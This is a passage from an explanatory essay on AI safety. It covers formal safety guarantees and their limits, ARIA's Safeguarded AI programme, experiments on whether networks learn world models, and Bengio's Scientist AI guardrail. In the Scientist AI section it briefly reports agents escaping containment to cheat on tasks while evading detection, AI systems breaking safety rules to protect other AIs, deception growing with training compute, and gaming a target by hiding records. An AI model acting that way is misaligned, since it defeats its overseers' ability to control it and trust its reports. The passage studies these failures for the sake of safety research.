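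For cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts. "The car does not hit anyone" is easier to formalise than "there is a pedestrian in this image". But the proof must then assume something about how often the camera network misses a pedestrian, and only testing can supply that number.

They also expect AI to help people write specifications by criticising drafts and producing cases where two drafts give different results. The CLEVER audit supports this, but harm to a person is much harder to define than the purpose of a short program.

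### Safe programs that no checker can certify

Even if people settled the world model and the specification, Rice's theorem, from 1953, would limit what a verifier could do. The theorem concerns the properties of what programs compute. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) explains that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has it. The theorem applies only to behaviour, and not to properties of a program's text that are easy to decide, such as whether it is longer than a hundred lines.

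Rice's theorem rules out a method that always decides correctly whether a program is safe. A method that confirmed every safe program but never finished on unsafe ones would still be useful. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines whether such a method exists. In its setup, a gatekeeper reads a program and decides whether it may run. The program must never perform a forbidden action, which Pérez-Acle pictures as opening a safe. The gatekeeper must support every verdict with a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check.

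Every violation has a certificate. If a program opens the safe at step 5,012, the certificate is the number 5,012, because anyone can run the program for that many steps and see the safe open.

Compliance, by contrast, cannot always be certified, because some safe programs have no certificate. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P and then opens the safe if P stops. The new program is safe exactly when P runs forever. If every safe program had a certificate, a computer could run P while searching for the new program's certificate. Eventually either P would stop or the search would succeed, which would settle whether P stops. But Turing proved that no program can settle this in every case.

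Adding more rules would not solve the problem, because a program can refer to itself, as in Turing's argument. Given any set of rules that never certifies an unsafe program, a programmer can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and opens the safe if it finds one. No such certificate can exist, because the rules would then have certified an unsafe program, so the program searches forever and is safe. The program is slightly longer than the rules, and adding a special rule to certify it creates a new set of rules that fails to certify another safe program.

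For some other requirements, even violations have no certificate in general. One example is the requirement that a program eventually answer every customer. Answering a thousand customers does not show that the next one will get an answer, and a customer who is still waiting may get one later.

The theorem shows that no sound system of certificates covers all safe programs, but some safe programs can still be certified. A program that stops at once is safe, and a gatekeeper can easily certify it. Even a program that runs forever can have a certificate, as the tank's controller does, because one short argument using V bounds the level at every moment. Pérez-Acle's summary, "no safe program can be cleared for good", therefore overstates the result.

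A time limit removes the impossibility. If the rule is only that a program must not open the safe in its first T steps, the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and see whether it does. But a checker that is always correct must run for about T steps on some programs. If it always finished well before then, a program could run the checker on itself and, within T steps, do the opposite of what the checker predicted. For a controller that has to run for ten years, simulating the whole run first is impractical.

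In practice, the gatekeeper doesn't need a verdict on every program. Pérez-Acle divides programs into those it must admit, those it must refuse, and the rest, and characterises the guarantee a checker can still give, a checkable list that contains all of the first group and none of the second. For example, in a programming language where only the instruction OPEN can open the safe and programs cannot rewrite themselves, a gatekeeper can admit exactly the programs whose text does not contain OPEN. This gatekeeper never admits a program that can open the safe, and it reads each program only once. It does refuse some safe programs, such as one that would open the safe only if 1 equalled 2. Accepting programs that come with a proof of safety would admit more of them.

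Pérez-Acle also ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction is not typical and comes from programs constructed to cause trouble. However, random programs are a poor sample of the programs people want to run. If a gatekeeper refuses every program it cannot certify, troublesome programs make it less useful but not less safe.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

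Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put the proposal into practice since mid-2024 through a programme that Dalrymple designed and first directed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper that checks its proposed actions.

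The programme had three technical areas. The first was to create languages for world models and specifications, and software for checking certificates. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists £14.2 million for the software. The second would train AI systems to use these tools, and ARIA offered a single £18 million grant for this whole area. The third was applications. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* reported that nine teams would work on methods for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees.

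ARIA cancelled the £18 million grant in November 2025, less than two months after the application deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. A special team to teach AI systems these skills seemed much less valuable to him because ordinary models were likely to acquire them anyway. He thought it more likely than not that he would have rejected every applicant.

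That forecast has held up well. Within a year, Anthropic was using Claude to prove security properties of software at a scale nobody could have afforded before.

ARIA then dropped its planned second round of applications in the physical world and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he stayed on as an adviser. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, set out in *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million to tools. Besides a technical reason for the new direction, Ammann gives a political one, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore try to make society more resilient instead.

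Software is a sensible place to look for early results, because a proof about it needs assumptions about a processor rather than about the weather or the public. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes a plan to work in eight-week sprints so that teams can raise their ambitions as AI improves.

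The work on tools is still aimed at physical systems. Ammann wants a common language for systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. When a system is too complicated for anyone to find a formula like V by hand, the plan is to train a neural network to act as the certificate and have a small trusted checker confirm it. Ammann also expects that, as machines take over the proofs, people will eventually have to trust only the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme therefore develops ways to show people the edge cases and hidden assumptions in a model, such as the size of the pump that feeds a tank. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that several of the theory projects had closed by late 2026, while others were continuing.

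In early December 2026, ARIA listed no finished system with a safety guarantee in its account of the programme. Among applications, it gave the most detail about a study of pharmaceutical supply chains, in which researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how drugs reach patients. The eight cybersecurity projects are too recent to judge. Even if they succeeded, they would not answer Dickson's objection, which concerns the physical world. The first-round application projects are more relevant to it. ARIA is letting them run to their planned end and is considering extending only a few. The whole programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

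## A network trained on planetary orbits, and what it had learned

Guaranteed Safe AI needs a world model, which for most of the world would have to be learned from data. Critics of present methods argue that a network can predict accurately without containing such a model, because it may not have learned the rule behind the data. They say that its answers therefore go wrong when circumstances change, and that only a different way of learning will help.

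Astronomy offers an old example of accurate prediction without the underlying rule. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r,

F = G·m₁m₂/r²,

where G is a constant. The same law covers tides, falling apples and spacecraft, about which Kepler's ellipses say little or nothing. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

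### Good predictions and wrong forces

The team simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and wrote the positions of these bodies as long sequences. Each coordinate could take 7,000 values, about 2 million kilometres apart. A transformer with 109 million weights then learned to predict the next position in each sequence. In solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the positions. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that a planet stays where it is.

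Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further, to give the force on a planet instead of its next position. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and the network's answers for the remaining points were poor. They repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the network's answers. Five random samples of the answers gave five different laws, including

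F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

Three of the five formulas the search returned did not involve distance. When a very simple method received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search returned Newton's law all five times.

In these simulations a heavy planet and a light one follow the same path, so the network could not infer the force from the path alone. The team therefore supplied two true forces from every test system, which left only the effect of distance to work out. The five strange formulas were all fitted to samples from one network, and symbolic regression returns a formula even when no short one fits well. They are good evidence that the network's predictions follow no simple law, but weaker evidence that it had learned five different laws.

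The team also tested three general language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's path with the force at 10 of its 450 points, and had to predict the other 440 values. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. The masses in a system are constant, so ten values are enough to check whether a quantity falls with the square of the distance. Most of the answers were poor, and no model's answers followed Newton's law, although the law surely appeared many times in all three models' training text. This was a small test, and the models are now well over a year old.

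### What the probe measures

The force test measures only one quantity. Vafa and colleagues also wanted a general measure of whether a network organises its inputs the way a given world model does. They call this measure an inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from a few examples in some ways rather than others.

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa explains the simplest case with a frog that moves along a row of lily pads, calling out "right", "left" or "stay" as it goes. The calls "right, right, left" put the frog on the same pad as "right" alone. To apply the probe, the team gives each pad a random label, 0 or 1, trains the network briefly on 100 labelled sequences of calls, and looks at its answers for other sequences. It repeats this with 100 sets of labels. Because the labels are random, only the pad reliably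 predicts a sequence's label. A network that keeps track of the pad should therefore give the same answer for sequences that end on the same pad, and often give different answers for sequences that end on different pads. The probe scores each tendency from 0, for guessing, to 1.

With five pads, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same pad alike and 0.68 for telling different pads apart, although every move it predicted was legal. In the board game Othello, where the state is the whole board, it scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the same two measures, while a transformer with no training on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, which makes sense because it only had to predict a legal move. For orbits, the state consists of masses, relative positions and velocities, and the network often gave similar answers for very different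 states and different answers for similar ones.

The probe can understate what a network has learned. When the team trained both Othello transformers to identify which colour had more pieces on the board, the one that had already learned to predict moves was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the other 75.4 per cent. That earlier training had clearly taught it something about the board.

### Kepler or Newton, depending on the design

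*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to details of the set-up. The 7,000 values of each coordinate entered the network as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from the data that value 3,500 lies next to value 3,501. The trained network had learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not work out distances or a force that depends on them.

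Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions during training so that the network would learn to tolerate small errors. They then searched the network's internal values for weighted sums that matched physical quantities. A network given up to 100 past positions encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match) and the force less well (about 0.9). A network given only the last two positions encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

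There is a simple reason for the second result. If a is the planet's acceleration and Δt the time between observations, then

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + a·Δt².

A network that has only a planet's two latest positions must work out the acceleration to predict the next one, and for a given planet the acceleration is proportional to the force. By limiting the network to those positions, the researchers themselves supplied an important part of Newton's insight, that the two latest positions are enough. Their planets also all orbited suns of the same mass. If the mass varied, this network would fail because it could not infer the mass from two positions.

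The experiment still shows that a transformer can represent Newton's law. It also suggests why ordinary training tends to miss it. The network with the long memory, which fitted ellipses, made more accurate predictions, so training that rewards only accuracy does not favor Newton's law.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give practically the same output for every input. Each takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture, in this case a skull. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and software altered the networks that drew those pictures to produce new ones. The second had the same layout but started with random weights and learned to copy the skull by gradient descent.

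Because the input is only a position, each hidden unit's activity also forms a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only in the output, after twelve layers of irregular patches. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while similar changes to the trained network distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder network's organisation unified and factored, because it represents each regularity once and represents separate features separately. They call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled, and suspect that large models are organised this way too.

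Their evidence about large models is weaker. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but in three more trials it gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. It seems to have used two separate mechanisms for the same kind of sum. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that its internal mechanisms may still be fractured, since the trained skull network also behaves perfectly despite being fractured inside. They may be right, but because their hypothesis fits both GPT-3's error and GPT-4's correct answer, it needs evidence from inside the models.

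Picbreeder's users found their best pictures among a vast number of shapeless blobs, and no one knows how to produce a language model that way. Kumar and colleagues also don't attribute the difference entirely to gradient descent. In earlier work, networks that software evolved towards a fixed target picture were also more bloated than the Picbreeder originals, so pursuing a single goal may matter more than the training method.

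### The fire engine and the blue line

Anders Hansen's group had made a related claim about image classifiers in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (Thesing, Antun and Hansen, 2019), starting from a version of its instability theorem for networks of fixed size. In the paper's example, a woman learns the word for "fire truck" in an unknown language from photographs. Every photograph of a fire truck happens to contain a small horizontal blue line, and no other photograph does. She cannot tell whether the word means a fire truck, a horizontal blue line, a blue line or any line. All four meanings fit the examples and any test photographs with the same flaw. If she has learned "horizontal blue line", she will be wrong when the line is erased, tilted or changed in colour.

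Thesing and colleagues call such a rule a false structure, meaning that it agrees with the true rule on every training example but disagrees with it somewhere else. They conjectured that current training leads classifiers to learn false structures because these are simpler than the true rule, and that this explains why the classifiers are both accurate and unstable. The network that classified every point correctly using x₂ and ignoring the stripes is an example. For evidence from real classifiers, they cited adversarial examples, some of which differ from the original picture in a single pixel.

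The definition is so strict that a network that errs on one picture in a billion has learned a false structure, just as much as one that fails whenever the blue line is missing. Thesing and colleagues suggest measuring how bad a false structure is by the probability of getting an input on which it gives the wrong answer. That probability is the error rate, which testers still have to estimate from samples.

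### When a network finds the rule

Some networks do learn the true rule. The best-studied case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. A small transformer trained on some of the possible sums first memorises them and gets nearly all the others wrong. If training continues long enough, its accuracy on the others climbs to almost 100 per cent. Alethea Power and colleagues, who discovered this in 2022, called it grokking.

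Neel Nanda and colleagues took such a network apart in 2023. It added numbers modulo 113, and it did so by turning each number into an angle and combining the angles. For every possible answer c to the sum a + b, it calculated

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which equals 1 only if c is correct. With k = 1, the nearest wrong answers score 0.998, so the network added up the results for several values of k to make the right answer stand out. Nobody had programmed any trigonometry into it.

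Grokking can take a long time. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which a transformer learned its training examples of modular division in under 1,000 steps but did not generalise until about step 79,000. They sped up grokking by training a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, and rewarding the first for being easy to compress. The first network then typically needed about a twelfth as many steps to generalise. This supports Kumar and colleagues' view that regular internal structure matters, and it makes gradient descent look less hopeless as a way to get that structure.

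Developers cannot yet count on grokking, however. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes three apparent findings from single runs of a network with about 12,000 weights, including that graphics processors suppress grokking. All three disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs with different random starting points.

### What counts as understanding

Whether the orbit network understood anything depends partly on the definition of understanding. Nguyen distinguishes accounts based only on performance, those based on how a system's internal states are organised, and those that require a connection to perception and action. The network understood orbits very well if judged by its performance on them, but not if judged by what it could do with forces.

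Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a definition of understanding that allows for degrees. A system understands some property of its subject if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, has a stable connection to the subject, and supports reliable predictions. Pure memorisation does not qualify. Freeborn argues that deep networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is fractured. Their internal variables do not match the natural ones of the subject, such as force and mass, and their knowledge consists of many pieces that each work locally instead of a few general principles. This describes the orbit network better than saying that it understood nothing.

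The open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 make the strong form of the sceptical view harder to hold. In May an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, and according to Novaknown, Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed six proof checkers in November. No system could have copied these results from its training data. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit experiment, called the Erdős result a real conceptual advance. He thought the AI had introduced some new, small-scale abstractions rather than merely searching by brute force, though it was still combining ideas already in the mathematical literature.

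We can infer little from these successes about how even a system's ability is across tasks. Nguyen points out that models able to solve research problems have also ranked 9.11 above 9.9. The published proofs are reliable because they were checked, so their reliability doesn't show that the system understood them.

### More reliable, but not guaranteed

Understanding and guaranteed reliability are separate goals, though critics of present methods often treat them as one. The evidence that understanding is linked to reliability is much better than the evidence that it is linked to guarantees.

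A system that has learned the rule should work better when the data change. If a spacecraft fires its engine or a second star passes by, the old ellipse no longer predicts the path, but the law of force still applies. The experiments partly support this. The network that grokked addition correctly answered sums that weren't in its training data, and in Othello, networks with better scores on the probe also tended to do better on new questions about the board. Where nothing changes, understanding may add no reliability, as with the two skull networks, which both draw every pixel correctly.

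A guarantee needs a specification, a set of inputs and a justification, and understanding alone provides none of these. People who understand addition make mistakes that a pocket calculator, which understands nothing, rarely makes. There are only 12,769 sums modulo 113, so a computer can check a network's answer to every one in moments. That guarantee is equally strong whether the network combines angles or has memorised a table. For larger problems, knowing a network's mechanism can shorten a proof about it, as the work on compact proofs found, but someone still has to write the proof.

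The rule itself may also be wrong. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and Newton's law predicts a rate that is off by 43 arcseconds per century. A network that had learned the law perfectly would make the same error, and even a complete understanding of the network would not reveal it.

### Tests that could settle the matter

Researchers can test whether a model has learned a rule or a pattern by changing the rules of the task. Someone who understands how to carry in ordinary addition can also add in base 9, where 7 + 5 is written 13. Kumar and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which language models did much worse on such variations than on the familiar versions. Those models are now old, and ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles with unfamiliar rules, has since become the best-known test of this kind. For orbits, researchers could make the force fall with the cube of the distance and measure how much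 new data a network needs to adapt. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

Researchers have also tested whether a learner can recover a known law, and the results have depended on how much help it gets. Vafa and colleagues' transformer did not find Newton's law of gravitation, but they note that Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered it in 2023 using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. A language model can recite the law without discovering it, so *NewtonBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can discover scientific laws, was designed to rule out answers from memory.

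In the most ambitious proposal, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested in February 2026 training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. A month earlier, his colleague Tom Zahavy had predicted failure. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) accepts that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it could not come up with the assumptions, because there was too little data to suggest them and no earlier premises to deduce them from. His argument rests on one historical case. The Erdős result does not refute it, because the axioms in that problem were already in place.

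Two teams have tried something similar. According to 张, Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and described several observations to it, such as light knocking electrons out of metal. It once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but mostly it imitated the language of old physics books. Nick Levine and colleagues used 1930 as their cut-off and found that their model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s because some documents had the wrong date.

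By late 2026 nobody had published a run of the test with Hassabis's cut-off. A failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, so a system might fail for lack of data. A success would be remarkable if the team could rule out leaks, but it would not show that the system was reliable. Einstein himself calculated in 1911 that the sun's gravity would bend starlight by about half the correct amount, and did not correct the figure until 1915.

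## Scientist AI, a learner meant to explain and not to act

The network that predicted orbits so well was not required to separate the law of gravity from other patterns that fitted its data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a learner that would write down candidate laws, keep many of them at once and give each a weight. It would answer questions with probabilities and have no goals of its own. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it as a guardrail that blocks another AI system's action when the estimated chance of harm is too high.

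### Theories and answers

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories, written as statements about causes and effects, that would explain the observed data. An inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X.

The theories get their weights from Bayes' rule. For a theory T and data D,

weight of T ∝ P₀(T) · P(D | T).

P(D | T) is the probability of the data if T is true. The prior P₀(T) is the weight of T before any data come in, and it halves with every extra bit needed to write T down. So among theories that fit the data equally well, the shortest gets the most weight.

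Suppose theory A gets a weight of 0.95 and theory B gets 0.05. If both fit the data equally well, A leads by 19 to 1 because it is a little over four bits shorter, which is about half a typed character. Writing the theories in a different language could reverse the order. Bengio and colleagues say that the choice of language is important and that part of the question is still open. The choice matters less as data accumulate, provided the theories make different predictions about those data.

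To answer a question, the inference machine averages the answers of all the theories according to their weights. Ordinary training is often riskier, because when several explanations fit the data equally well, a network can put all its confidence in one of them without changing its loss.

Nobody can list every theory, so neural networks would have to approximate both the world model and the inference machine. The world model would be trained with generative flow networks, a method for producing objects with probability proportional to a given score, in this case the prior multiplied by P(D | T). It would then generate training data for the inference machine by picking a theory and simulating what would happen if it were true. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the advantage of this approach with Go. The rules fit on one page of code, but playing well takes a large network, and AlphaGo became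 superhuman by training on games generated from the rules.

But the rules of Go were known in advance, and Bengio and colleagues concede that this approach has generally done less well when the world model has to be learned. They also note that, as of early 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in narrow fields.

### Neither imitation nor reward

Bengio's group argues that a language model may pick up human drives, including self-preservation, from its training text. Reinforcement learning adds another pressure by favouring outputs for their effects. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to evade detection. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation could explain some behaviour that serves no goal the user set, such as breaking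 safety rules to protect other AI systems.

Scientist AI would treat text as evidence about the world. If someone claims on a website that the Earth is flat, the training data would record that the website contains this claim. The system would treat "the Earth is flat" as a separate statement and would have to estimate its probability from everything else in the data.

The data are also fixed before training, and developers never adjust the system based on what happens after people act on its answers. This matters even for a system that only makes predictions, because if training rewarded long-run accuracy in the real world, it might also reward making the world more predictable. An election forecast can also change the election, so users could ask what the result would be if nobody saw the forecast.

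These measures remove an incentive for Scientist AI to steer events, but people could still use it to build an agent. They could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answers and feed back the results. Bengio and colleagues therefore also want a guardrail around Scientist AI.

### A bound on the chance of harm

The guarantee behind the guardrail comes from an earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024). It considers an AI system that proposes an action whose true chance of harm is unknown. The paper assumes that one theory in a set is correct, but nobody knows which. Relying on the theory that predicts the most harm is always safe, because the true chance of harm can't be higher than that prediction.

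Return to theories A and B, and suppose that A puts the chance of harm from some action at 0.001 and B puts it at 0.5. The weighted average is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.026.

A guardrail that blocks actions with a risk above 5 per cent would allow this one if it used the average. A cautious guardrail uses the highest risk given by any theory that still counts as plausible. If theory B counts as plausible, that risk is 50 per cent and the guardrail blocks the action.

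A cutoff α determines which theories count. A theory is plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the heavier theories. B therefore counts as long as α is no more than 0.05. The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the inequality

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm | T) over all plausible T

holds for every action at every time, provided that α < δ · P₀(true theory).

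The proof rests on the fact that the truth rarely looks very bad for long. Each new observation z multiplies the odds of a rival theory R against the true theory T by P(z | R)/P(z | T). If T is true, the average of this factor is

Σ P(z | T) · P(z | R)/P(z | T) = Σ P(z | R) ≤ 1,

so the odds of the rivals don't grow on average. Neither does 1/w, where w is the weight of the true theory. A positive quantity that doesn't grow on average has at most a chance δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, then, w never falls below δ · P₀(T). That is above the cutoff, so the true theory is always among the plausible ones.

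This argument holds even if the data change over time, which is unusual among statistical guarantees for learned systems. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the guardrail can eventually use a simpler rule and rely on the single theory with the largest product of weight and harm. Here that theory is B, with 0.025 against 0.00095 for A. But the theorem doesn't give the number of observations after which this rule becomes safe.

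### What caution costs

Out of 1,000 actions like this one, the cautious guardrail blocks about 999 harmless actions to prevent one harmful one if A is true. If B is true, it prevents about 500 harmful ones.

More evidence would help decide between them. Each time somebody takes such an action and no harm follows, the odds of B roughly halve, and after three such outcomes its weight is below 0.01. But if B is true, three trials have a 7 in 8 chance of doing harm at least once, so the evidence has to come from a safer source, such as old records. Some theories that count harmless actions as harmful may also fit any amount of data. Limiting the overcaution this causes is the first of six open problems listed by Bengio and colleagues.

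The condition on α makes the guardrail much stricter than the example suggests. For 95 per cent confidence, α must be smaller than 0.05 times the prior of the true theory, so a cutoff of 0.05 is always too high. If writing down the true theory takes 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, its prior is about 8 × 10⁻³¹ and α must be below 4 × 10⁻³². A theory of anything interesting would be far longer, which would make α smaller still. The guardrail would then have to block an action even if the only theory under which it is dangerous has almost no weight.

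The 2024 paper includes a small experiment with a simulated ten-lever slot machine. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, and one of 1,024 possible hidden rules determines which features raise the average payout. The machine explodes if a single payout exceeds a limit, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. A player gets up to 25 pulls, and the team ran 10,000 games for each setting.

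With α close to 0, the cautious guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and the machine often exploded. In between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the weighted average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The true rule starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no assurance for α above about 0.001, and 95 per cent confidence requires α below 0.00005. In this experiment, the theorem therefore applies only to settings close to 0, where the guardrail blocked almost everything.

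Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the total risk. Even a guardrail with access to the true rule allowed many explosions when it accepted risks of up to 10 per cent per pull. If every pull carries a 10 per cent risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is 93 per cent.

### Where the guarantee can fail

The theorem assumes that the true theory is among those considered. If the true theory is C, under which the action does harm 90 per cent of the time, and C is missing, the cautious figure of 0.5 is too low. More data won't necessarily correct it, because they shift the weight to whichever available theory best predicts the observations, and that theory may still be wrong about harm.

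Bengio's group replies that theories can be of any length and can use ordinary language, mathematics or computer code, so they can express every known scientific model. The system could also start with all the theories that human scientists have proposed. This is a good answer to the worry that the true theory can't be written down, but the network also has to find that theory. The 2025 paper compares the search to that of a visually impaired person who is trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, and who can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. A guardrail that takes the maximum over the theories it has found can similarly miss the dangerous one.

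Another gap is that the theorem uses exact Bayesian weights, which a neural network only approximates. Bengio and colleagues claim that more computation makes Scientist AI both more accurate and safer. The training objective has a single best solution, the Bayesian answer, and the world model can generate as many practice examples as the computers can handle. They contrast this with 2024 experiments in which deceptive behaviour increased as developers trained language models with more computation. In the meantime, they would estimate the size of the network's errors and lower the limit for blocking actions to allow for them.

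The claim is sound in the limit of unlimited computation, but it doesn't quantify the error for any practical amount of computation, and it assumes that training gets close to the best solution. An agent might also search for actions whose danger the network underestimates, just as attackers search for pictures that fool an image classifier. The 2024 paper lists this among its open problems. More computation also can't make up for missing evidence. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is toxic, even the exact Bayesian answer may be wrong.

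The proposal also requires someone to define harm. It treats different readings of a safety rule as different theories and blocks an action if any plausible reading forbids it. This handles ambiguity much better than committing to one reading, but it doesn't help if every reading omits the harm that occurs.

Caution solves one version of this problem. In the earlier hospital example, the hospital could meet its target by no longer recording patients' pain. One theory might define harm as patients' suffering and another as suffering that appears in the records. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories predict the same data, so no evidence can favour one over the other. With a small enough α, both stay plausible. If the first theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail blocks the plan before anyone stops recording.

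### What LawZero has proved and built

Bengio launched the Montreal nonprofit LawZero to develop Scientist AI. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports a further CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany.

In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published the most detailed safety argument for Scientist AI, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which analyses a revised design. A network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. An Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might account for the evidence, and the Predictor also estimates their probabilities. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared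 with giving no answer.

Training always stops short of the perfect Bayesian answer, so every real Predictor makes errors. The paper asks how likely it is that these errors happen to let a harmful plan through. To find out, it sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are set at random, as they are before training. Let C be the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. Then

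P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R.

If at most one in a billion random Predictors in each band is dangerous, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines, because the overall share is an average over the bands and no band's share exceeds C · R.

The result therefore depends on the values of C and R, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They give reasons to expect both to be small. C should be low because training gives the Predictor no signal about the consequences of its answers, and so does not favour dangerous ones. R should be low because a serious harm would require many errors in the same direction. In their example, a mental-health chatbot can gradually harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100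 critical turns in each user's conversations. If 1 per cent of Predictors make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They offer that figure only to give a sense of scale. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but the intuition depends on it. A Predictor that underestimates how emotional dependence builds up could misjudge all 10,000 turns because of a single gap in what it has learned. Programs written by separate people failed together for similar reasons in Knight and Leveson's experiment. R is also hard to check by sampling, because networks with random weights almost never have the low loss of a trained one.

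The theorem also measures danger by the ideal Bayesian answer instead of by what actually happens. If the data don't reveal a hazard, a Predictor that ignores it doesn't count as dangerous. The argument also assumes that a guardrail with perfect Bayesian answers would be safe over a whole deployment, although small risks can add up, as they did with the slot machine.

The argument does not cover misuse, honest mistakes, agents built around the Predictor, or groups of interacting Predictors. *AI Safety* therefore treats Scientist AI as one component, to be combined with independent verification and operational controls.

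The July paper reports no measurements of a trained Predictor. It sets requirements for the program that would separate facts from claims in raw text but doesn't supply a finished algorithm. The same month, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero expects to use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

### Experiments that would test it

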